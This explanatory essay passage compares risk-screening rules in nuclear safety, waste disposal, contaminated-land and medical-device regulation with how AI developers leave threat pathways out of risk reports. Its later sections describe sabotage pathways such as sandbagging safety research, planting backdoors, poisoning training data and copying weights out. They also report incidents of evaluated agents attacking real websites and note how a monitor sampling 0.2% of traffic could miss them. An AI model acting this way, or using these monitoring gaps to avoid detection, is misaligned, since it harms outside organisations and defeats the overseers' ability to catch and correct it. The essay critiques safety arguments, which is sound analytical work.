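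The fire-risk manual NUREG/CR-6850, by the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, applies the same idea to a plant's rooms and areas, which it calls fire compartments. An analyst may screen out a compartment if fires there would damage the core less than once in 10 million years and cause a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100 million years. The combined risk from all screened-out compartments must also stay below 10% of the plant's risk from internal events, for both core damage and large early releases.

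Suppose internal events at a plant would damage the core 5,000 times in a billion years. The cap on the total for screened-out fires is then 500, and the cut-off for each compartment is 100. Four compartments have a frequency of 90 each and ten have 40 each. All fourteen fall below the cut-off, but their total of 760 exceeds the cap. If the analyst lowers the cut-off to 50, the four compartments at 90 return to the detailed analysis and the other ten total 400, which is within the cap.

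Under the NRC's manual, the analyst keeps the screened-out compartments in the computer model in less detail. Their risks are left out of the final total, but the analyst must report the sum of those risks separately, so a reader can add it back. This takes little extra work because the analyst has already estimated the risks to screen the compartments.

Drouin and colleagues instead cap the same compartments at 5% of the plant's total fire risk. In the example, if fires would damage the core 40,000 times in a billion years, this cap is 2,000 instead of 500. If fires would do so only 2,000 times, it is 100. The cap therefore loosens as a plant's fire risk rises, which is hard to justify when the purpose is to protect a decision.

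Neither percentage accounts for the margin between the result and the decision limit. If the limit is 10,000 and the assessed result is 9,700, the margin is 300, but 5% of the result is 485. An analyst could therefore stay within the 5% cap and still reach the wrong conclusion. Drouin and colleagues handle this by judgement, requiring a more convincing argument for an omission the closer the result is to the limit.

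### Cutting off a calculation

Nuclear analysts also use software to drop combinations of failures. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. Software then lists the minimal cut sets, which are the combinations of failures that are just enough to cause the accident. For example, a plant might lose outside power once in a hundred years and have two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three coincide once in a million years.

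A large plant can have far too many cut sets to calculate, so the software discards any with a frequency below a truncation limit. The analyst can't add up what the software discarded, but can lower the limit step by step and see whether the total settles down. In this invented example, the frequencies are again per billion years:

| Truncation limit | Calculated core damage frequency | Increase from previous row |
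|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | |
| 0.1 | 9,200 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 9,700 | 5.4% |
| 0.001 | 9,900 | 2.1% |

An analyst who stops when a tenfold reduction adds less than 5% can stop at the last row. The increases are 1,200, 500 and 200, each about 0.4 times the one before. If that pattern continues, the remaining cut sets add about 130 in total.

The total doesn't always converge as the cutoff is lowered. Each tenfold reduction in the cutoff brings in cut sets that individually contribute about a tenth as much as those from the previous step. If there are also ten times as many of them, every step adds the same amount and the total keeps growing. An analyst who looked only at the contribution of each discarded cut set would miss this.

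The check also depends on the probabilities in the fault tree. If contaminated fuel can stop both generators at once, the two failures aren't independent. If this happens one time in a thousand, the plant loses all power once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the first calculation suggested. Drouin and colleagues therefore require screening to allow for failures with a common cause. They also suggest that the combined probability of all the human errors in a sequence should not go below 1 in 100,000 without a detailed study of how the errors depend on one another. Otherwise an analyst could make almost any sequence look negligible by multiplying several modest probabilities.

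### Items that look minor because they are expected to work

Two standard measures describe how important a component is, and a component can score high on one and low on the other. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the calculated risk that comes from cut sets containing the component's failure. Risk achievement worth is the risk if the component is certain to fail, divided by the present risk.

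Suppose the core damage frequency is 10,000 per billion years. A pump fails one time in ten, and cut sets that include its failure contribute 5,000 of that total. A valve fails one time in a million, and cut sets that include its failure contribute 10.

| | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk if it is certain to fail | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 50% | 55,000 | 5.5 |
| Valve | 0.1% | about 10,010,000 | about 1,001 |

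If the pump is certain to fail, its cut sets become ten times as frequent and contribute 50,000, while the other 5,000 stays the same. If the valve is certain to fail, its cut sets become a million times as frequent. The valve contributes little only because the analyst assumes that it almost always works. If it really fails one time in a thousand, its cut sets contribute 10,000 instead of 10, and the plant's risk doubles.

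An analyst who screens by Fussell-Vesely importance would drop a valve that adds little to total risk because it rarely fails. The analyst might then stop inspecting the valve, which could make it fail more often, and the reason for dropping it would no longer hold. Screening by risk achievement worth would keep the valve, because risk would rise sharply if it failed.

Truncation can make both measures understate the valve's importance. Suppose the valve's contribution of 10 comes from a hundred cut sets of 0.1 each. With a truncation limit of 1, the software discards all of them. The valve then has a Fussell-Vesely importance of zero and a risk achievement worth of 1, as if its failure made no difference. To measure its importance correctly, the analyst has to set the valve to "failed" before truncating.

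Drouin and colleagues give the example of an analyst who screens out tornadoes because barriers protect the plant from flying debris. If workers temporarily move a barrier, that reason no longer holds. The owner therefore has to check whether each proposed change affects the grounds for earlier screening.

### Nuclear waste: ten thousand years of possible events

Planners of a waste repository have to consider a much longer period. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores radioactive waste from US weapons programmes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of performance assessments* (2006), its performance assessment need not consider events or processes with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years. That averages to a chance of one in 100 million per year, the same as the lowest cut-off for initiating events at reactors.

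This rule sets a cut-off for each event but does not cap the combined probability of the events it excludes. If a hundred independent events each fall just below the cut-off, the chance that at least one occurs is almost 1%. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) general guidance on radioactive waste, in the copy on CustomsMobile, provides some protection by applying the same figure to "categories of events or processes". If drilling is a category, an assessor cannot divide it by depth, decade and type of drill until every piece falls below the cut-off, although someone still has to decide how broad a category should be.

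An application must also list all the events, processes and combinations of them that could affect the repository, show which ones the assessment includes, and explain why it leaves out the rest. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the plant, classifies each exclusion as based on low probability, low consequence or regulation.

The rules for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository in Nevada, include all three reasons. The probability limit is the same one in 10,000 over 10,000 years, and the NRC requires a technical basis for including an item as well as for excluding one. EPA's standards in the Code of Federal Regulations also allow an item to be excluded by consequence if omitting it would not significantly change the results in the first 10,000 years. This is close to the margin test, but it concerns the calculated results rather than the decision.

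Regulations, by contrast, may exclude a contributor for reasons unrelated to its size. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines an "unlikely" event as one with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000 but at least 1 in 100 million. Analysts must consider such events in the main assessment of Yucca Mountain but exclude them from the groundwater assessment. Yet an event near the top of this range has almost a one in ten chance of happening within 10,000 years. Its exclusion reflects the scope of the groundwater standard and is not evidence that the event is minor.

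The New Mexico rules also cover future mining. Nobody can estimate what people will dig for over the next 10,000 years, so the regulation sets the probability of mining at one in 100 for each century. If the centuries are independent, this gives a 63% chance of mining during the whole period. The assessor must assume that miners remove all the valuable minerals, but only once, and may limit the analysis to how this would change the flow of water through the rock. These assumptions may be wrong, but everyone can see them, and the applicant cannot exclude mining by choosing a lower probability.

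### Contaminated land: a share of the risk or a fixed level

An assessor may find more than a hundred chemicals in the soil, water, air and fish at a polluted site, but a few usually account for nearly all the risk to people. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (1989), the manual for the federal programme that cleans up such sites, includes a concentration-toxicity screen for identifying those that contribute little. The assessor multiplies each chemical's concentration by a measure of its toxicity and compares the score with the total for all chemicals in the same medium, such as drinking water.

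EPA's *Selecting Exposure Routes and Contaminants of Concern by Risk-Based Screening*, guidance from one of the agency's regional offices, identifies two problems with the screen. It comes late in the procedure, after experts have spent time on chemicals that they then discard. At some sites, those chemicals take up more than 90% of the effort. The screen also measures only relative risk, so it always keeps at least one chemical, even in a harmless medium.

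The regional office instead uses a table of fixed concentrations for nearly 600 chemicals. Each concentration corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or, for other illnesses, to a tenth of EPA's reference level for exposure. The assessor drops a chemical for a given medium if the highest concentration found there doesn't exceed the figure in the table, and drops the whole medium if no chemical exceeds its figure.

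An invented site shows the difference. The relative screen here drops anything below 1% of the total for the medium.

| Medium and chemical | Cancer risk per million people | Share of medium | Relative screen | Fixed screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, chemical A | 5,000 | 99.2% | Keep | Keep |
| Water, chemical B | 40 | 0.8% | Drop | Keep |
| Fish, chemical C | 0.01 | 50% | Keep | Drop |
| Fish, chemical D | 0.01 | 50% | Keep | Drop |

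The relative screen drops chemical B, which is 4,000 times as dangerous as either chemical in the fish. The conclusion that the water is unsafe does not change, because A alone is enough to support it. But if engineers remove A, B still poses a risk of 40 in a million, which the assessment has not analyzed in detail. EPA allows the regional method only in baseline assessments, which describe a site before any cleanup, and not for setting preliminary cleanup goals.

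The regional procedure has no cumulative cap, so fifty chemicals, each with a risk just below one in a million, could together pose a risk of nearly 50 in a million. Using each chemical's highest concentration makes this less likely, because few people are exposed to the worst sample of every chemical.

EPA keeps a list of the screened-out chemicals and has the assessor consider restoring some of them, for reasons that include exceptional toxicity, persistence, mobility and a tendency to build up in living things. A chemical that accumulates in fish may be below the cut-off now but exceed it later. The assessor can therefore account for properties that a single measurement misses, while still applying a simple rule to the other chemicals.

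### The objection to ignoring small risks

Philosophers call a risk small enough to ignore *de minimis*, after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include a threshold for ignoring small risks. They present a dilemma that depends on whether a person applies the threshold to each risk separately or to all of them together.

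Suppose someone is certain to die from one of a million equally likely causes, and the rule is to ignore any risk below two in a million. Each cause falls below the threshold, so applying the rule to each one separately means ignoring a certain death. Any risk can be ignored if it is divided finely enough. Applying the threshold to the total risk avoids this, but requires knowing all the small risks to add them up. Stefánsson and Lundgren object that ordinary people, with limited time and information, can't use such a rule.

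Another objection doesn't depend on splitting risks. Imagine an analyst ranking two playground paints by health risk. The paints are identical except that one has a one in a billion chance of poisoning a child. If the analyst ignores that chance, the paints tie, but the safer paint should rank higher because it is never worse and sometimes better. Replacing "improbable" with "abnormal" in the definition of a negligible risk doesn't help, because the analyst would still ignore the only difference between the paints.

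In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) report that the risk researchers Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". A knowledge threshold would allow people to ignore a small risk only if they have strong evidence that it is small. This would prevent some careless omissions, but it doesn't solve the splitting problem, because people could still ignore each of a million risks if they knew very precisely that each was one in a million.

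### The same dispute over medical devices

Guidance in the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical-device risks, let manufacturers discard negligible risks. European standards bodies added annexes to their 2012 edition explaining that EU law did not allow this. The EU's device directives required manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible, however small, and to weigh all the risks together against the device's benefit.

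The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. A manufacturer who finds a tiny risk of skin irritation therefore can't dismiss it just because the device would be acceptable anyway. If a different adhesive would remove the risk without making the device worse for patients, the manufacturer has to consider using it.

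### Does screening by effect on a decision escape the objection?

Nuclear assessors can reply that they claim only that a more detailed analysis would lead to the same decision, not that any risk is acceptable. In its fire manual, the NRC warns against confusing the screening criteria with the criteria for accepting a risk.

A cumulative cap deals well with splitting because it applies to the sum of the risks, and dividing a risk into pieces doesn't change the sum. If a certain death is divided among a million possible causes, their probabilities still add up to 100%, which exceeds any sensible cap.

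Screening by effect on the decision also works for the playground example. The two paints are otherwise equal, so even a one in a billion difference in the chance of poisoning can change their ranking, and the analyst can't omit it. The analyst could safely omit the same chance of poisoning if the question were whether the paint's total risk is below one in a thousand, and the assessed risk were one in a million.

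The problem of limited information is harder. An assessor who applies a cap has to estimate everything below it, which is close to the task that Stefánsson and Lundgren consider impossible for ordinary people. Bounding analysis partly solves this problem, because setting an upper limit for a whole group of hazards takes much less information than estimating each one. For example, a nuclear analyst can assume that a fire destroys everything in a room without studying each cable. But this works only if someone can identify the worst credible outcome, and it gives no bound on hazards that nobody has listed.

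EU law requires a decision about whether to reduce each risk of a medical device, as well as a decision about whether to approve the device. A tiny risk may be irrelevant to approval, but it is still relevant to the decision about reducing risks, so a manufacturer can't leave it out of that analysis just because it doesn't affect approval. Similarly, a developer who shows that a pathway doesn't affect the decision to release a model hasn't shown that the pathway needs no safeguard.

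If a regulator makes a hundred separate decisions and each omits a risk too small to matter, the omitted risks can still add up to more than the public would accept. A cap within each decision can't prevent this, so someone has to set a limit across all of them. The reply therefore holds for a single threshold decision with a well-supported cap, but it doesn't justify ignoring small risks in general.

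### Which rules carry over to AI

An AI evaluator can adopt the rules on documentation almost unchanged. The New Mexico repository's three steps (list the possible events, mark the ones included and give a reason for each omission) need no probabilities. EPA's practice of listing discarded chemicals for reconsideration is clearly useful too, since a model's ability in a minor area may grow quickly between releases. So is the nuclear rule that each reason for an omission must hold for every way of running the plant. Anthropic's classifiers were on for ordinary users but off on the contractor platforms, so an argument that depended on them held only for ordinary users.

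The valve example applies directly to safeguards. A pathway may look minor because the evaluator assumes that a classifier will block it. The evaluator can check how much depends on that assumption by estimating the risk with the classifier off. If the risk rises a thousandfold, the pathway isn't minor for screening purposes, and the evaluator needs evidence that the classifier works. Drouin and colleagues' rule against assuming rescue by operators supports this practice.

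They also don't apply their simple component cut-offs to shared equipment, because a part that contributes little to one system's failures may disable a second system as well. AI capabilities are often shared across threat models. Skill at planning long projects might add little to one biological pathway but still affect cyberattacks and automated research, so an evaluator who screens it out of one threat model shouldn't assume the result holds for the others.

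The frequency cut-offs do not transfer to AI evaluation because they depend on records of burst pipes, failed pumps and floods, and on physical models where records are lacking. AI evaluators have very little comparable evidence for catastrophic misuse. An evaluator who set a cut-off of one in 10 million per year would mostly be choosing a number and then choosing estimates that fall below it.

Evaluators can more often estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed. Nuclear analysts make a similar estimate when they calculate how likely a fire, once started, is to damage the core. The rule for external hazards allows a one in ten chance of core damage, but this is safe only because the hazard itself occurs less than once in 100,000 years. Without a limit on the number of attempts, a one in ten chance of success would be a very weak reason to leave a pathway out.

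Unlike earthquakes, attackers also respond to what defenders do. Suppose 100 attackers a year can choose between two routes. The main route succeeds 10% of the time and the secondary route 2%, so all of them choose the main one and ten succeed. The secondary route contributes nothing to the risk, so its Fussell-Vesely importance is zero. The developer then adds a safeguard that cuts success on the main route to 0.5%. An evaluator who had screened out the secondary route would predict one success every two years. If the attackers switch routes, two succeed each year, four times as many as predicted.

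For AI misuse, a pathway's present share of attempts is poor evidence that it is safe to omit, because people may turn to it once the main pathway closes. The evaluator needs to know how well the secondary pathway would work for someone who had no better choice.

The mining rule offers a way to proceed without knowing the number of attempts. A regulator, or an evaluator if no regulator does so, could set an assumed number of serious attempts per year for every assessment. With 100 attempts a year and a limit of one success in ten years, an attacker's chance of success across all available pathways could be at most one in 1,000. The assumed number might be badly wrong, but critics could dispute it openly, and developers could not lower it just to leave out a particular pathway.

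## Leaving out whole threat pathways

A developer decides to leave out a whole threat model before it runs any tests, so no test result can show that the threat is bigger than expected. The evaluation's conclusion depends on how the developer chose which threats to test and on its argument that the threats it left out are small. Anthropic has published both in some detail, and its argument changed between February and August 2026.

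### How Anthropic chooses its threats

Anthropic studies many kinds of harm, including self-harm, political bias, job losses and cyberattacks, but its risk reports cover only a few. In an appendix to its February report, Anthropic explains that it expects better safeguards and analyses from concentrating on a small number of risks. It sets priorities by asking:

- how large the damage could be and how likely it is, taken together
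- whether AI clearly adds to the risk that other technologies and background conditions already create
- whether the scenario is plausible in light of history, so that attacks that have been rare or less damaging rank lower unless AI is likely to change the pattern
- whether work on the threat would also prepare the company for others, and whether the threat would arrive with little warning.

Anthropic sometimes estimates expected damage by multiplying the size of each harm by its probability and adding the results. For example, a one in 1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, while a one in ten chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected loss of 100, so the rarer event ranks higher. At other times Anthropic weighs damage and likelihood informally.

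These criteria rank threats, as the relative screen does for chemicals at a polluted site, but they don't show that the lower-ranked threats are small. A developer with time to evaluate only four threats will drop the fifth whether it is a thousandth the size of the fourth or almost equal to it.

Leaving out lower-priority threats limits what Anthropic can conclude. It rated the risk low for each threat it prioritized, and the omission doesn't affect that finding. But Anthropic also concluded, taking those ratings into account, that its work so far passes a cost-benefit test for society. Such a test has to count all costs, including harms from the threats Anthropic left out.

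### What the criteria left out

The February report has four categories: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research and development. It has no category for nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic's earlier plans included. In its policy history, Anthropic (2026) describes safeguards planned in October 2024 against misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear technologies, and a threshold for the same group added in March 2025. By July 2026, the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, covered only chemical and biological weapons.

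The criteria suggest a plausible reason for giving nuclear and radiological weapons lower priority. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which advice cannot supply, so AI's contribution is less clear. A radiological weapon is easier to make but would probably kill far fewer people. These grounds are reasonable, but they don't quantify the remaining risk.

Chemical weapons share a category with biological weapons but are in practice a lower priority. For novel weapons, Anthropic is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19. Few chemical attacks could reach that scale, because chemicals can't spread from person to person as pathogens can. The lower priority is consistent with Anthropic's choice of only biological tasks for its automated tests of Opus 5.

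In May 2026 Anthropic also narrowed the novel-weapons threshold to its current test of whether a model can replace scarce specialists. Zvi Mowshowitz considers such replacement a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that route. For instance, a model might help a team of ordinary scientists try many more designs without replacing any specialist.

Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields where very fast progress from automated research could be dangerous, but for now it evaluates only AI research. It gives three reasons: current models are probably best suited to this field, it is easier to assess, and faster AI research could lead to all the other threats. If models are strongest at AI research, a low result there makes a high result in robotics less likely. This is a form of dominance argument. Ease of assessment is a good reason to start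 with AI research but is not evidence that the other fields are safe.

Some exclusions concern attackers instead of harms. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic says that defending against such attackers would take more investment in security than it has made so far. It is therefore excluding a pathway that it cannot yet block, which does not show that the pathway is small. These attackers could run a stolen copy of the model without Anthropic's classifiers, so an argument that depends on those classifiers does not apply to them.

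### Two other ways to draw up the list

OpenAI uses different criteria. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a capability becomes a "tracked category" if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It made nuclear and radiological capabilities "research categories", along with sandbagging (deliberately performing poorly) and a model's ability to copy itself, and studied them without applying the full system of thresholds and safeguards.

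Requiring a harm to be measurable helps an evaluator write a usable threshold. But it is a weak reason for omitting a pathway, because a harm can be both large and hard to measure. OpenAI partly answers this objection by keeping such harms under study.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves developers less choice. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks of similar scale.

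Nuclear weapons, cyberattack and manipulation are on the EU's list but have no category of their own in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic says it covers any further legal requirements in separate documents, so a threat missing from the report may still appear in one of those. The missing category shows only that Anthropic gave the threat no overall rating in the report.

### The missing chapter on cyberattack

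Cyberattacks are the most disputed omission. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's standard for severe harm was lower in 2025, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A major cyberattack could meet OpenAI's standard without meeting Anthropic's. thezvi says he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

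The August report provides evidence for his view. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, notes that offensive cyber capability has no chapter, no formal rating and no threshold in Anthropic's policy, yet identifies it as the biggest source of change in the report. This capability affected the misalignment rating, the monitoring of internal use, how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and the defences against competitors who train their own models on Claude's answers.

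Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model was much better at offensive cyber tasks than earlier ones, so it withheld the model from the public. It later released the same model, with broader safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. Because the threat of cyberattack changed the release decision, it can't count as minor for that decision under the margin test.

Anthropic took these precautions without a formal category, so it did not ignore the danger. OpenAI, which does track cybersecurity, also slowed the release of its model Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios. Unlike OpenAI's policy, Anthropic's sets no cyber threshold at which it would have to act, and readers have no rating to compare from one report to the next.

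Like planning skill, cyber skill matters to other threats. It could help a model steal its own weights, plant a weakness in Anthropic's code or damage another company, even if a cyberattack alone would be too small to be a catastrophe.

### A list of ways a model could do harm on its own

Anthropic also has to choose which pathways to include within a single threat model. Its analysis of sabotage, which it now calls misalignment in high-stakes settings, examines a list of pathways by which a model could cause a catastrophe without anyone asking it to.

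In the October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, the list had nine pathways. Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It found these general points reassuring but not sufficient "on their own", so it analysed the most important pathways individually.

Anthropic then promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model could fully automate entry-level AI research. It did so because its policy required a case against misalignment risk once a model reached that threshold, and Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule this out.

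In February 2026 the list had eight pathways. For each one, Anthropic estimated how many misaligned actions a model would have to take and how difficult they would be. It then rated the factors that reduce the risk. The main ones are monitoring and the model's lack of propensity, meaning it has shown no tendency to pursue misaligned aims.

| Pathway | Actions required | Protection from lack of propensity | Protection from monitoring |
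|---|---|---|---|
| Performing poorly across safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting backdoors in code for future models | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning future models' training data | Moderate number, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying model weights to an outside server and operating there | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
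| Running an unmonitored copy inside Anthropic | Moderate number, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Manipulating decisions in major governments | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

In the first pathway in the table, a model could slow down safety research by writing buggy code, choosing unpromising experiments and wasting time. Each act would be easy and would look like an ordinary mistake. Monitoring offers little protection because the model might not need to reason about such simple choices, so a monitor might have nothing suspicious to read. Anthropic relied mainly on its finding that the model had no goals that would make it do this often. It also noted that people took part in every critical part of the research, and estimated that selective poor performance was unlikely to make a particular experiment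 take more than four times as long.

A developer can shorten a list of pathways by merging them as well as by dropping them, so Anthropic's move from nine pathways to eight does not by itself mean that it covered less. For example, the February report treats an unmonitored copy that runs for less than a few days as targeted sabotage.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Claude Mythos Preview, also has a section on specific pathways. The August report, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2, again lists eight pathways. They match those in the February report, except that "undermining" replaces "sabotage" in three of the names.

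The threat model changed more than the list of pathways did. In February, Anthropic included harm from "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, as well as harm from a model pursuing dangerous goals. According to thezvi, the August version explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. Accidents could therefore drop out of the analysis even though all eight pathways remained.

### February's claim about unlisted pathways

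In February Anthropic acknowledged that misaligned behaviour could lead to catastrophe in many ways besides those it listed, and that nobody understands these other ways deeply. It claimed that the listed pathways, together with others that have similar risk factors and mitigations, cover the "vast majority of relevant risk", but it did not argue that the list was sufficient.

The reasoning behind this claim is spread over several pages. Put together, it has these steps:

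1. Most routes to catastrophic sabotage require either many misaligned actions or a few difficult ones.
2. A model that took many such actions in different settings would probably have shown consistent dangerous goals in testing, and Opus 4.6 did not.
3. A model that attempted something difficult would probably make visible mistakes. A handful of clear detections could lead Anthropic to withdraw the model, modify it or watch it more closely.
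4. Most of the risk from unlisted pathways comes from routes with the same requirements, so the same protections reduce it.
5. The risk from sabotage as a whole is therefore very low.

The best defence of an incomplete list is that Anthropic doesn't have to imagine every target a model might attack if any serious attack would require planning that the model can't hide. Nuclear analysts use similar reasoning in a bounding analysis of a fire.

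The argument is weakest for a pathway that requires only one simple action. None of the seven pathways with definite ratings combines few actions with low complexity. Anthropic recognises that its general findings give less assurance as the required actions become fewer and easier. It says that monitoring the specific pathway then becomes more important, but nobody can set up such monitoring for a pathway that isn't on the list.

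The "vast majority" also needs a definition. It could mean most of the risk before Anthropic's protections or most of the risk that remains after them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk before protection is 100, and that the listed pathways and others like them account for 95. If the protections remove 99% of that 95 but don't reduce the 5 from other pathways, those other pathways make up 84% of the remaining risk. A claim about the original risk therefore can't support a low rating for the total risk unless the uncovered part is small in absolute terms.

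Similar mitigations also fail in similar ways. The mitigations for every pathway in the table rely at least moderately on the model's lack of propensity. If Anthropic's tests of the model's goals are wrong, all eight pathways become more dangerous, as do the unlisted ones that depend on the same finding. Anthropic says a large change in its evidence about any one of training, alignment, safeguards or capabilities could increase the risk substantially.

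In the pilot, Anthropic found its general points insufficient for the most important pathways, so it analysed those one by one. An unlisted pathway gets no individual analysis, so only the general points apply to it. The unlisted pathways may be less important and need less assurance, but that assumes the search for pathways found the important ones.

### August's claim that the list is sufficient

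The August report has a more formal argument. Anthropic starts with the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its protections fail to prevent, and divides it into three parts:

total risk = covered + uncovered + engineered

The covered part arises unintentionally and follows one of the eight pathways. The uncovered part also arises unintentionally but follows a pathway outside those eight. The engineered part comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately put into the model, for example by poisoning its training data.

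Anthropic then breaks the covered part down further. thezvi sets out the scheme. Misalignment may already be known or still unknown, and severe unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across many situations, or depend on a particular context. For each of these three types,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that protections fail to prevent

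If the probability is 10%, the expected harm is 1,000 units and the protections stop 90% of it, for example, the type contributes 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 10 units. Anthropic gives verbal ratings instead of numbers. The argument as a whole then has these steps:

1. Every unprevented harm belongs to exactly one of the three main parts.
2. The covered part is very low. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, so severe misalignment would probably have become visible, and Anthropic would probably limit the harm from most other kinds.
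3. The uncovered part is low because "threat modeling is sufficient". This is Claim 7. Anthropic looked carefully for routes to catastrophe, and the eight pathways cover the serious ones it could identify.
4. The engineered part is low, because planting a capable backdoor without detection is difficult and few people would want to cause a catastrophe this way. This is Claim 8.
5. The total is therefore low.

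The opening step writes the total as a sum of three parts, which is true by definition. Anthropic then needed a value for every part, including the one it knew least about, so it had to make a stronger claim than in February. Writing the total this way is an improvement because readers can see where the argument depends on an omission. It also settles the ambiguity in "vast majority", since all three parts measure harm that remains after protection.

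There is little support for Claim 7. Anthropic's main evidence that the uncovered part is small is that its own staff tried to think of worse pathways and couldn't. This has some value, since they know their systems well and have strong reasons to look. But a failed search is informative only if it would probably have found a worse pathway had one existed, and Anthropic gives no measure of how likely that was.

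thezvi rejects Claim 7 even though he considers the list useful and necessary. He compares it with a "held out test set". In machine learning, developers test a model on examples that they kept out of its training, because a good score on familiar examples doesn't show how the model will handle new ones. Anthropic knew the eight pathways when it planned its defences. Its success in arguing that each is under control may therefore say little about pathways for which it made no plans.

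He also objects to the form of many of Anthropic's arguments. Anthropic often identifies the clearest version of a danger, shows that this version requires a capability current models lack, and infers that the danger is small. A less clear version might not require that capability. For instance, a model would need long and reliable planning to steal model weights and run a business on them, but might not need it to leave the weights where a criminal could take them. Anthropic itself mentions that even an ineffective attempt of this kind could help thieves.

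Claim 8 has a similar weakness. Someone could deliberately put a flaw into a model for a limited purpose, such as favouring a product or a political cause, and accidentally cause much worse harm. Showing that few people want a catastrophe does not rule this out.

Anthropic could test its list by having a second team write one without seeing the original. Suppose the original has eight pathways, the new one has ten, and six appear on both. The first team found six of the second team's ten, or 60%. If the first team also found about 60% of all the pathways, its eight imply a total of about 13. The two teams together have found 12 different pathways, so about one is missing. If only two pathways appear on both lists, the same calculation gives a total of 40, with 24 still missing.

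If two teams list threat pathways independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many pathways both teams missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate would probably be too low here, because people with similar training overlook similar things. It also wouldn't measure how dangerous the missing pathways are. Even so, a large overlap would be better evidence that few pathways are missing than one team's inability to think of more. The second team's new pathways would also be a fair test of whether Anthropic's existing defences work against threats it had not considered.

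### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached outside systems and acted against real organisations. These incidents test both versions of the argument.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran one cyber challenge 122 times in late July. It had removed the models' normal safeguards and deliberately given them internet access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, agents took action against real targets in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

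According to thezvi, models in Anthropic's own evaluations had unintended internet access in 141,006 cases, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review of past records, which it began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

None of the eight pathways describes an agent attacking an unrelated organisation during a test. The closest describes a model copying its weights to an outside server, but these incidents did not depend on such copying. The list therefore missed a kind of behaviour that occurred within months of its publication.

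These incidents are evidence about the premises, particularly the premise about shared protections. They do not directly refute either claim, because both claims concern catastrophic harm and nobody has reported harm on that scale from the incidents. A defender of the list could call the incidents serious but far too small to count as "relevant risk".

The institute's runs provide little evidence about protections in normal use, because the institute had switched those protections off, but the runs are relevant to propensity. A model that attacks real targets while working on a test problem may have no hidden goal and may only be pursuing its task too far. Anthropic's argument from lack of propensity, however, depends mostly on not finding dangerous goals, and an agent can do harm without one. thezvi makes this point about the events at OpenAI, where he thinks most of the harm, including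 damage to the company's training process, was incidental.

Anthropic's own incidents are a better test of detection, and they are evidence against its reliability, because an outside event prompted the review that found them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that the incidents behind the new rating all took place on one kind of internal traffic, and that Anthropic's fuller monitor sampled 0.2% of that traffic. This can only apply to Anthropic's own evaluations, since the institute's runs were not internal traffic.

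At such a low sampling rate, detection depends on how often a model reveals what it is doing. If an attack includes 50 revealing exchanges and the monitor samples each independently, it has about a 10% chance of sampling at least one. With 500, the chance is 63%. At the 25% rate that Anthropic used for potentially harmful actions by its most common coding agents, ten exchanges would give a 94% chance. Another monitor, which reads only the model's output, covers some of the same traffic at a higher rate. Even if a revealing exchange is sampled, later filters may discard the warning before it reaches a person.

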